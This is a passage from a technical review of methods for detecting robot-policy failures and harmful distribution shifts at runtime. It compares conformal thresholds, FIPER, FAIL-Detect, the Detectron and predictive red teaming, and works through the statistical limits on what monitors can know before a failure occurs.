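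The average has to come from separate runs, because a run that helped to set it will lie closer to it than a new run would. This leaves fewer runs for setting the threshold. If the engineer has 50 runs and puts 20 in group A, the remaining 30 give a rank of 30, so the highest deviation sets the threshold. Five of Xu and colleagues' real-robot calibrations had 12 to 18 runs in group B, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% limit. With 12 runs, setting the threshold at the highest deviation limits false alarms to 1/13, or 7.7%, so the nominal 5% could not be guaranteed even without a shift.

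A band also compares each step of a new run with the same step of earlier runs. A robot that needs a second attempt to grasp an object falls behind and can leave the band even though it later succeeds. Lee and Har keep the threshold constant because a shift can change how fast the robot works.

### Nine scores under one band

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, works with any score that doesn't require data from failed runs to compute or train. They compare nine such scores. Five use only the robot's observations, two use only its actions (STAC and a measure of smoothness), and two use both.

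Their own score, logpZO, uses observations. They train a network f on successful data to predict the step that turns an observation's features O into random noise from a standard bell curve. For a new observation, the score is

|O + f(O)|²

The sum looks like ordinary noise when the observation is familiar, and its squared length is moderate. With an unfamiliar observation, the network's step tends to miss that target and give a greater squared length. The formula doesn't use the policy's actions, so logpZO measures only how novel the observation is.

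The four simulated tasks were placing the nut, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another and assembling a frame. In half of the tests, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 cm during the run. A pair of real arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create shifts in the folding task, the researchers crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. For the spill, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one.

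The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real arms. An engineer, who has to choose a score beforehand, would probably do somewhat worse. logpZO came first most often, in 7 of 12 comparisons on the real arms and 9 of 16 in simulation (9 is from a figure caption; the text says 10).

Half of these comparisons use a "weighted accuracy" that looks odd. The printed formula weights the share of failures detected by the share of runs that succeed, and the share of successes without an alarm by the share of runs that fail. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time, a detector that raises an alarm on every run would score 0.9. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO does especially well on this measure, so I would not rely much on its lead.

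The fastest scores raised the alarm, on average, before a successful run would have finished, but they did not necessarily predict the failure. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarm came as the nut slipped from the gripper or as both arms dropped the hammer, which is early enough to stop the robot but too late to prevent the drop.

The time-varying band made detection much faster. On the nut task, where successful runs took 151 steps on average, STAC raised alarms after 352 steps with its usual constant threshold and after 119 with the band. STAC needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

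### Requiring two warnings

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method designed to avoid alarms on harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time.

Römer and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by passing the observation through the policy's own image encoder and feeding the resulting features to two more networks. One has random weights that never change. The other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first network's outputs, and the score is the difference between the two outputs. The difference grows on unfamiliar features because the second network was not trained on them. Römer and colleagues argue that the policy's encoder already discards details that do not matter to the task, so this score should respond less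 to a new wall colour than a score computed from raw images.

To score the actions, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 plans from the policy, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and computes the share of plans that put the gripper in each cell at each future step. The score is the entropy of these shares in bits, summed over the steps of the plan. At a single step, the entropy is 1 bit if half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with each half within one cell. It is 3 bits if the plans scatter evenly over eight neighbouring cells. Variance could easily rank the first case higher, because left and right are far apart. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window, so a single odd image does not trigger an alarm.

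FIPER raises no alarm in a repainted room if the observations look unfamiliar but the plans still agree. The policy may also hesitate in a familiar scene because the demonstrators did, but the novelty score then stays low, so FIPER again raises no alarm. By requiring both warnings, FIPER tries to flag only novelty that disrupts the policy. Like entropy alone, it can miss confident mistakes. Lee and Har show a policy that picks up a bowl and puts it where the plate stood during training, although the plate has moved. If all the plans agree on the old position, FIPER raises no alarm.

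Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair under a table. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. On average, FIPER detected 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Alarms in failed runs came after 30% of the maximum run length. They also ran logpZO on the same tasks, which amounts to an outside test of that method. It detected only 55% of failures but raised false alarms in 16% of successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.69. All these figures use the window and threshold type that worked best for each method on the test runs.

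The table compares FIPER with its action score alone, to show how much the second condition adds.

| Task | Test runs | Failures detected, actions only | Failures detected, both | Successes without an alarm, actions only | Successes without an alarm, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 76% | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 84% | 61% | 62% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 300 | 99% | 98% | 43% | 44% |
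| Folding a rope | 20 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 70% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 93% |

Also requiring an unfamiliar observation loses almost no detections, but it prevents few false alarms outside the chair task. About three quarters of the average improvement comes from that task, which has 20 test runs. The idea is sensible, but the evidence that combining the two conditions produces the improvement is weak.

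The rope and chair tests are the most relevant to harmless novelty because every run began from an altered starting condition. FIPER raised false alarms in 30% of the successful runs with the rope and 7% of those with the chair. For the simulated tasks, Römer and colleagues report average scores instead of separate false alarm rates. Both scores were lower in successful runs under shift than in failed runs without shift, as they should be, and the gap was wider than for the other methods they tried.

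None of the simulated tests used a harmless shift, meaning one that leaves the expected cost unchanged. The success rate fell from 89% to 57% on the sorting task, from 60% to 36% on stacking and from 40% to 29% on pushing. The successful runs are lucky or easy cases within a harmful shift, and they may differ from runs under a harmless one, such as a repainted room where the policy works as well as before.

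### Outside tests and later methods

Lee and Har tested FIPER's two scores separately, but not together, on 6,000 simulated runs of a large vision-language-action policy. The runs covered 12 sets of altered tasks, with moved objects, changed scenery, or objects of a new colour or size. They compared these scores with their own, which measures how much the policy's actions vary under small random changes to its weights.

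| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement under weight changes | 0.866 | 0.760 |
| FIPER's action entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 |
| FIPER's novelty score | 0.736 | 0.630 |

Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which came from the 50 familiar runs. In one set of tasks, the objects looked different but the policy still succeeded in 93.6% of runs, so the shift was close to harmless. On these tasks, action entropy had an AUROC of 0.848 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.537, barely above chance. The entropy score helped distinguish failures from successes, but the threshold was wrong for the new objects.

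The ranking of the scores also depends on the task. When a real arm had to pick up a black cup instead of the green one used in training, the novelty score did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.908 against 0.725 for action entropy. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar images and failures tend to occur together in such a confined task.

Like *SAFE*, some later methods set the threshold from successful runs only but use failed runs as well to build the score. *FailureSpot* (2026) applies the same kind of band to a detector trained with time-step labels for 15% of the training runs. *VLA-Scope* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the outcomes of recorded runs, with the predicted type of shift as one of its inputs. *Foresight* (2026), which bases its score on a world model, sets the permitted false alarm rate at 2% on two benchmarks, 10% on a real robot and 20% on another benchmark, which makes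 the results hard to compare.

### What the false alarm limit leaves out

The conformal guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. Suppose the score is a random number drawn once per run. If the threshold is the 49th smallest of 50 such numbers from successful runs, a new successful run will exceed it with probability 3.9%, which satisfies the guarantee. A failed run will exceed it with the same probability, so the detector will miss about 96% of failures.

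FIPER has the same one-sided guarantee. It raises an alarm only if the action score crosses its threshold, which happens in at most a fraction δ of familiar successes, and a second condition is also met. Adding the second condition therefore cannot push the false alarm rate on familiar successes above δ, but it can increase the number of missed failures, which the guarantee does not limit. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on missed failures would require failure data.

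Even the limit on false alarms does not cover FIPER's main results, which use a separate threshold at each time step, so the chances of a false alarm accumulate over the run. With the conformal band, FIPER has the same balanced accuracy of 0.78, but it raises fewer false alarms and misses more failures. It detects 72% of failures instead of 91%, and its alarms come after 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%. Römer and colleagues conclude that the conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

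A harmless shift that raises the scores of successful runs also breaks the guarantee. In the example with 50 runs, h was 3.0. Suppose new paint adds 1.5 to the largest deviation of every run without affecting the robot's success. Any run whose largest deviation would have been above 1.5 now triggers an alarm. If half the calibration runs had a largest deviation above 1.5, the false alarm rate rises from about 4% to about 50%.

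This happened to Xu and colleagues on their real arms. With bands calibrated in the familiar setting, most of their scores did worse after the shift, and some flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, the same kind of band worked well with the raised camera. They reply that many of the successes on the real arms were slow or jerky, and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be true, but then slowness and jerkiness belong in the cost function, where a designer can decide how much they matter. Otherwise, one could excuse almost any false alarm afterwards by saying the run looked bad.

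They also propose calibrating a new band from successful runs in the new setting. For the crumpled towel, this took 17 successes. The policy succeeded in 58% of runs there, so collecting them means about 29 runs, including 12 failures. By then, with a training bound of 0.1, the batch test on costs would already have detected the harm, so the new band comes too late to reveal it.

Römer and colleagues also exceeded their target false alarm rate. Averaged over permitted rates from 1% to 10%, the conformal band gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs and the constant conformal threshold in 13%. They attribute this to the shifted test runs and suggest that more calibration runs, kept separate from those used to train the novelty score, might help. They had used the same runs for both purposes, so the proof does not apply. Even with separate runs, a constant threshold calibrated on only 10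 runs per real task could not guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or 9.1%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of how often thresholds meet their false alarm targets. The researchers trained failure predictors on 14 divisions of a set of simulated tasks. The constant conformal threshold met its target in 57–71% of the divisions on familiar tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on unseen tasks.

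The result on familiar tasks is less worrying than it looks, because the conformal limit holds only on average over calibration sets. With 50 independent calibration runs and the 49th score as the threshold, about 28% of calibration sets will give a true false alarm rate above 5%, even with no shift. Small test sets add further variation to the measured rate. The drop on unseen tasks is too large for these effects to explain. Fourteen divisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The predictors had also learned from failures, but their thresholds were set by the same rule that success-only methods use.

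Podolinsky and colleagues object to guarantees that cover false alarms alone, since a missed failure may injure someone. Their method tests each candidate threshold on labelled successes and failures, and keeps it only if, with 90% confidence, false alarms stay below one limit and the share of failures caught before they happen stays above another. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 divisions for most targets. When it returned one, both limits always held on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the false alarm limit held in 40–86% of cases.

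The comparison slightly favors the new method because it leaves out the divisions where no threshold qualified, while the conformal rule had to produce a threshold in all 14. Part of the improvement also doesn't depend on failure data. With 50 successes, an engineer could reduce the chance of a true false alarm rate above 5% from 28% to about 8% by using the highest score as the threshold instead of the second-highest. But successful runs alone can't provide the limit on missed failures, however many there are.

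## What can be known about harm before any outcome is seen

Operators would most like to recognise a harmful shift before the robot finishes its first run in a new place. Whether a monitor can do this depends on what it observes and what its designer is willing to assume.

### Two shifts that look alike

Take one harmless shift and one harmful shift. Let P be the distribution of the monitor's inputs under the harmless shift and Q their distribution under the harmful one. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever its input falls in some set A, then

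false positive rate + false negative rate = P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

If the two shifts give the monitor the same inputs, P(A) equals Q(A), so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 1 whatever A is. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate then misses 95% of the harm, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

If P and Q differ, Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. Therefore

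false positive rate + false negative rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. A monitor reaches the limit if it raises an alarm on exactly the inputs that are more likely under Q than under P. Random choices can't improve on this, because a monitor that makes them only averages the error rates of deterministic monitors.

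Wind doesn't affect the depth image taken before take-off, so the distance for that image is 0, and a larger network or a better-designed score can't change that. More images don't help either, because a thousand images from a thousand flights also have the same distribution in both cases.

The drone's motion after take-off depends on the wind. Suppose its sideways drift in the first half-second follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, centred on 0 cm in still air and on 5 cm in the wind. The total variation distance between the two curves is then 0.79. An alarm that triggers when the drift exceeds 2.5 cm has false positive and false negative rates of about 11% each, and no other rule based on this drift gives a lower sum of the two rates. Averaging the drift over four independent take-offs reduces each rate to about 0.6%. Adding a motion sensor would therefore help the monitor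 detect wind more than refining its analysis of the first image.

This calculation assumes that the designer knows both distributions and which one is harmful. A drift of 5 cm is evidence of wind, but the policy might correct for the wind. The limit also applies to every pair of shifts. If an off-centre parcel makes the drone drift by the same amount at take-off but then does no harm, a detector that measures only the drift can't distinguish the parcel from the wind, and the error rates for that pair again add up to 1.

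### The same images with more failures or fewer

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlimited unlabelled data, meaning inputs without the correct answers, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at deployment. This holds even if the monitor has the exact joint distribution of inputs and correct labels in training and the exact distribution of inputs at deployment. It also needs assumptions about the shift that determine how labels depend on inputs at deployment.

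Suppose a robot clears cups from a table. It breaks glass cups if it grips them firmly and drops steel cups if it grips them gently. In training, half the cups are glass and half are steel, and 90% of the glass cups and 30% of the steel ones are shiny. The policy grips shiny cups gently and dull ones firmly, so it fails on dull glass cups and shiny steel ones, which together make up 20% of the training cups. In a new kitchen, 90% of the cups are shiny, for one of two reasons.

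| | Training | Every cup is glass | More cups of both materials are shiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny cups | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Failure rate | 20% | 10% | 24% |

The all-glass kitchen shows label shift, where the mix of materials changes but each material looks the same as before. The other kitchen shows covariate shift, where the mix of shiny and dull cups changes but the chance that each kind is glass stays the same. A camera that records only whether each cup is shiny gives the same data in both kitchens, yet failures halve in one and increase in the other. If the monitor's designer knows which kind of shift has occurred, the monitor can compute the failure rate. Otherwise, the monitor can't even establish whether the shift is harmful.

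(Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two error rates differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong. The rates coincide if both classes are equally common in training and the classifier splits the inputs halfway between them. The argument needs only one classifier for which they differ.)

Equipment can cause the same ambiguity. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a change in a model's inputs may come from the population or from a fault in the data pipeline, and that estimating the change's effect requires knowing which. For a robot, darker images could come from a darker room or a dirty lens.

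Wind violates the covariate-shift assumption for a monitor that receives only the depth image, because the same image now leads to a crash more often. Adding the drift to the monitor's inputs makes the assumption more reasonable, since the same image and drift together may well lead to a crash as often as before. But the training data must then include flights with that much drift, or they contain no information about whether such flights crash.

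Despite their negative result, Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimator. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs below it equals the classifier's known error rate. They then use the share of new inputs below that threshold as the predicted error rate at deployment. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' and acknowledge that it must fail on some kinds of shift.

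### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, assume covariate shift and look for new inputs on which the training data leave the answer open. Their test, the Detectron, takes a batch of n unlabelled inputs and works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the batch. Each input in the batch has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right.
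2. Remove the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five new classifiers.
3. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagreed.
4. Raise an alarm if this share is above the 95th percentile of the shares from 100 batches drawn from the training distribution.

If the training data determine the labels for the new inputs, a classifier can't assign different labels without also misclassifying familiar inputs. SCOD uses a similar idea when it estimates how much an output could change under the weight changes that the training data permit, but the Detectron trains the alternative models.

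The table shows how often the test detected three real shifts when it used the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions. This version usually did at least as well as the one using the plain disagreement rate.

| Shift | Performance before and after | Detected with 10 inputs | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | Accuracy 87% to 77% | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | Accuracy 93% to 81% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
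| Heart-disease records from other countries | AUROC 0.88 to 0.70 | 45% | 88% | 100% |

With ten tissue images, the Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best alternative method. Even if a pathologist had checked the classifier's answer on each of the ten images, an exact binomial test at the 5% level would detect a rise in the error rate from 7% to 19% only about 29% of the time. Ten images therefore contain too little evidence about the error rate to explain the 97%, so the Detectron must be responding mainly to how different the new hospital's images look.

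That is useful only if images that look different in this way also cause errors. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, a 2026 study of tissue images, images from two outside sites differed greatly from the training data, but the model's performance dropped substantially at only one of the sites.

Ginsberg and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a shift as harmful if several models that do well on the training data disagree with each other more often on the new data. This definition doesn't include the deployed model's error rate, so a shift can count as harmful even for a perfect classifier. Their 5% limit on false alarms applies when the data hasn't shifted, and all three shifts in the table made performance worse, so those results don't measure how often a harmless shift would trigger an alarm.

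*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how disagreement between two models can cause a false alarm. The deployed classifier is perfect, and the new inputs lie to one side of the training data, where it still gives the right answers. A second, flexible model can follow the same decision boundary through the training data but bend away from it among the new inputs. The two models then disagree on some of those inputs, which triggers the alarm.

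A repainted room could trigger the same false alarm for a robot policy with a colour camera, because a second policy could act as before in familiar rooms but turn left whenever it sees red. SCOD similarly responds to a wall colour absent from training. The test would also miss the wind, because a second policy couldn't disagree on the first images without also disagreeing in training.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared the Detectron with their own method on health-survey records. The Detectron detected 96–98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 40–74%, and 2–4% of its alarms were false. Part of this comparison looks suspicious, because the Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests on batches of 100 records with no shift. Its threshold should keep that rate near 5%, so the calibration batches probably differed from the later ones.

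Later work also tries to avoid alarms on harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the retraining with random draws of the classifier's last layer. The paper proves that its monitor detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and about how the true labels depend on the inputs.

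Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) checked the condition behind such a proof in *When to Trust a PFN*. Their monitor is for networks that make predictions from tables of data. It briefly trains part of the network to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying correct on a labelled reference set, and raises an alarm if the network can do both easily. Their theorem explains why this should work under severe shifts, but its condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. When they directly measured the effect that the proof relies on, they found it on nine of the ten, so the method may work well in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply.

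### Tracking an estimated failure rate

Amoukou and colleagues adapt the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing the true errors with estimates. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the first model's error from the input alone. They then flag cases whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, chosen so that at most 20% of the flagged cases in the calibration data have low true errors. At deployment, the monitor needs only the share of flagged cases.

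For a pass-or-fail task, the argument takes two steps. Some failures go unflagged, so

failure rate ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

Nobody observes the wrongly flagged share at deployment, so Amoukou and colleagues assume it is no larger than in calibration. The sequential test then works as before, with its lower bound computed for the right-hand side.

Suppose a robot originally fails in 12% of runs. The second model flags 10% of all runs based on their first images (8% that fail and 2% that succeed). In a new building, it flags 30%. The failure rate there must then be at least 28%, and the monitor will raise an alarm once there are enough runs to estimate the flagged share confidently.

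This conclusion is wrong if the building just has red walls that the second model associates with failure. The flagged 30% could consist of 8% that fail and 22% that succeed, with the overall failure rate still at 12%. The assumption rules out this case, so the method is protected against false alarms only under harmless shifts that don't raise the wrongly flagged share.

Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in about half of the shifts in their own data. When it failed, the excess was often below 0.01. They show that subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but measuring the excess requires true outcomes. Zhang and colleagues, who use a few true outcomes to correct predicted ones, object that such assumptions are hard to validate.

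Observing a few outcomes would help test the assumption. In the example, the assumption allows at most about 7% of the flagged runs to succeed, but 73% succeed with the red walls. If someone watched five randomly chosen flagged runs to the end, the chance of seeing at least two successes would be 98% with the red walls, but only 4% if the success rate were at the 7% limit.

The estimates need not be very accurate. In experiments on four tabular datasets, the second model explained only 10–26% of the variation in the true errors, yet the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors without a threshold detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data, with income classifiers trained on one state in 2014 and applied to other states and years, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2%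 of its alarms were false.

These figures depend on the monitor's definition of harm, which is a rise in the share of errors above a chosen level rather than a rise in average cost. When Amoukou and colleagues ran tests for both definitions using the true errors on the four tabular datasets, the threshold test found harm in 2,971 of 7,273 shifts and the average test in only 1,218. Some of this gap may arise because the average test detects harm more slowly, but a designer who cares about average cost can't assume that the 11% figure applies to it.

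The main experiments also use a more sensitive variant of the test, which compares the bound with the original share of runs that failed and were flagged. In the robot example, this share is 8%, while the overall failure rate is 12%. The variant's guarantee covers only a rise in flagged failures, so it can raise an alarm when the policy is no worse. This can happen if the failure rate stays at 12% but the second model begins to flag every failure.

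Like any failure predictor, the second model must be trained on errors similar to those it will have to predict. In an experiment on photographs of faces, the first model did badly on men with blond hair, who became more common after the shift. The second model's training data already included such men. The method therefore suits known kinds of failure that become more frequent, such as when a drone encounters more of the narrow gaps it already has trouble flying through.

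### Rehearsing a change before deployment

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts how often a policy will fail under a named change, such as blue lighting, without running the robot under that change. An image-editing model follows a written instruction to apply the change to 100 images from the start of runs in familiar conditions, and a vision-language model filters out poor edits. The method then measures how far the policy's internal features for each edited image lie from its features for familiar images.

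Majumdar and colleagues use much the same rule as Garg and colleagues to turn these distances into a failure rate. Their two grasping policies failed in about 35% of familiar runs, so they set the threshold at the distance that 35% of familiar images exceed. The predicted failure rate under a change is the share of edited images whose distance exceeds that threshold.

They checked the predictions with more than 500 runs on a real arm, covering three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres raised one policy's failure rate from about 35% to about 90%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more. The results table compares predicted and measured failure rates across all twelve changes,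 and also shows the results of using real images of each change instead of edited ones.

| | Policy with a separate motion planner | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average gap, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation measures how well the method orders the changes from most to least harmful, with 1 for a perfect ordering. Majumdar and colleagues describe the gaps for edited images as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 runs per change. That is fair for the gap of 0.10, but chance alone would rarely produce an average as large as 0.19. Real images did not give smaller gaps, although there were only about 20 per change. This suggests that unrealistic edits are not the main source of error and unfamiliar features are an imperfect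 guide to failure.

Matching the overall rate doesn't ensure that the 35% of familiar images beyond the threshold come from the runs that failed. The method therefore still relies on novelty, and can flag a harmless change as harmful if the change alters the policy's features. It also misses anything a camera can't record, such as wind or Majumdar and colleagues' example of an object whose mass changes but whose appearance doesn't.

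The predictions were good enough to guide training. The researchers collected about an hour of demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most, and retrained one policy on them. Its success rate under those changes rose to two to seven times what it had been. It also improved under other lighting and table colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

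Whether rehearsal counts as observing failures first depends on the aim. This method simulates no failures, because it edits only the first image of each run. It does use the real failure rate in familiar conditions, which Majumdar and colleagues estimated from 30 runs per policy, about ten of which failed. A full simulator does produce failures, and Farid and colleagues trained their failure predictor on thousands of simulated crashes. Such crashes damage no real robot, so they hardly count if the aim is to avoid damage, but they do count if the aim is to recognise harm without an example of it, because each one supplies the outcome that unlabelled data lack.

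To learn when drift caused by wind becomes harmful, engineers could simulate flights at several wind speeds, record the drift and crash rate at each, and set the alarm at the drift where crashes become common. The drone could then respond to a real gust before its first real crash. But the engineers would have to anticipate both wind and harmless causes of drift, such as the off-centre parcel.

### What each kind of evidence provides

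The table sets out what each approach needs, what its guarantee covers, and whether a failure has to come first.

| Evidence | What the monitor or its designer must observe | What the guarantee covers | Must a failure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred costs | Costs of runs in the new place, for all runs or a random sample | False alarms under any harmless shift, if the sampling assumptions and the training bound hold | Yes, or at least costly runs, in the new place |
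| Recorded failures | Labelled failures, and usually successes, from similar conditions | Missed failures and sometimes false alarms, while conditions stay similar | Yes, in earlier runs or a simulator |
| Value or planning model | The robot's state or surroundings, with a learned value function or a planning cost | At most sampling error, not mistakes in the model | Not necessarily |
| Actions | The policy's outputs on new inputs | Nothing about harm, unless the designer knows how the change affects the actions' results | No |
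| Successes only | Scores from successful runs | False alarms on similar successful runs, but not missed failures | No |
| Unlabelled data | Inputs from the new place and labelled data from the old one | False alarms if nothing has changed, or if an assumption about the shift holds | Not in the new place |
| Simulated shifts | Edited images or simulated runs for a list of possible changes | Nothing about the real change, unless the simulation matches it | Only in simulation or in familiar conditions |
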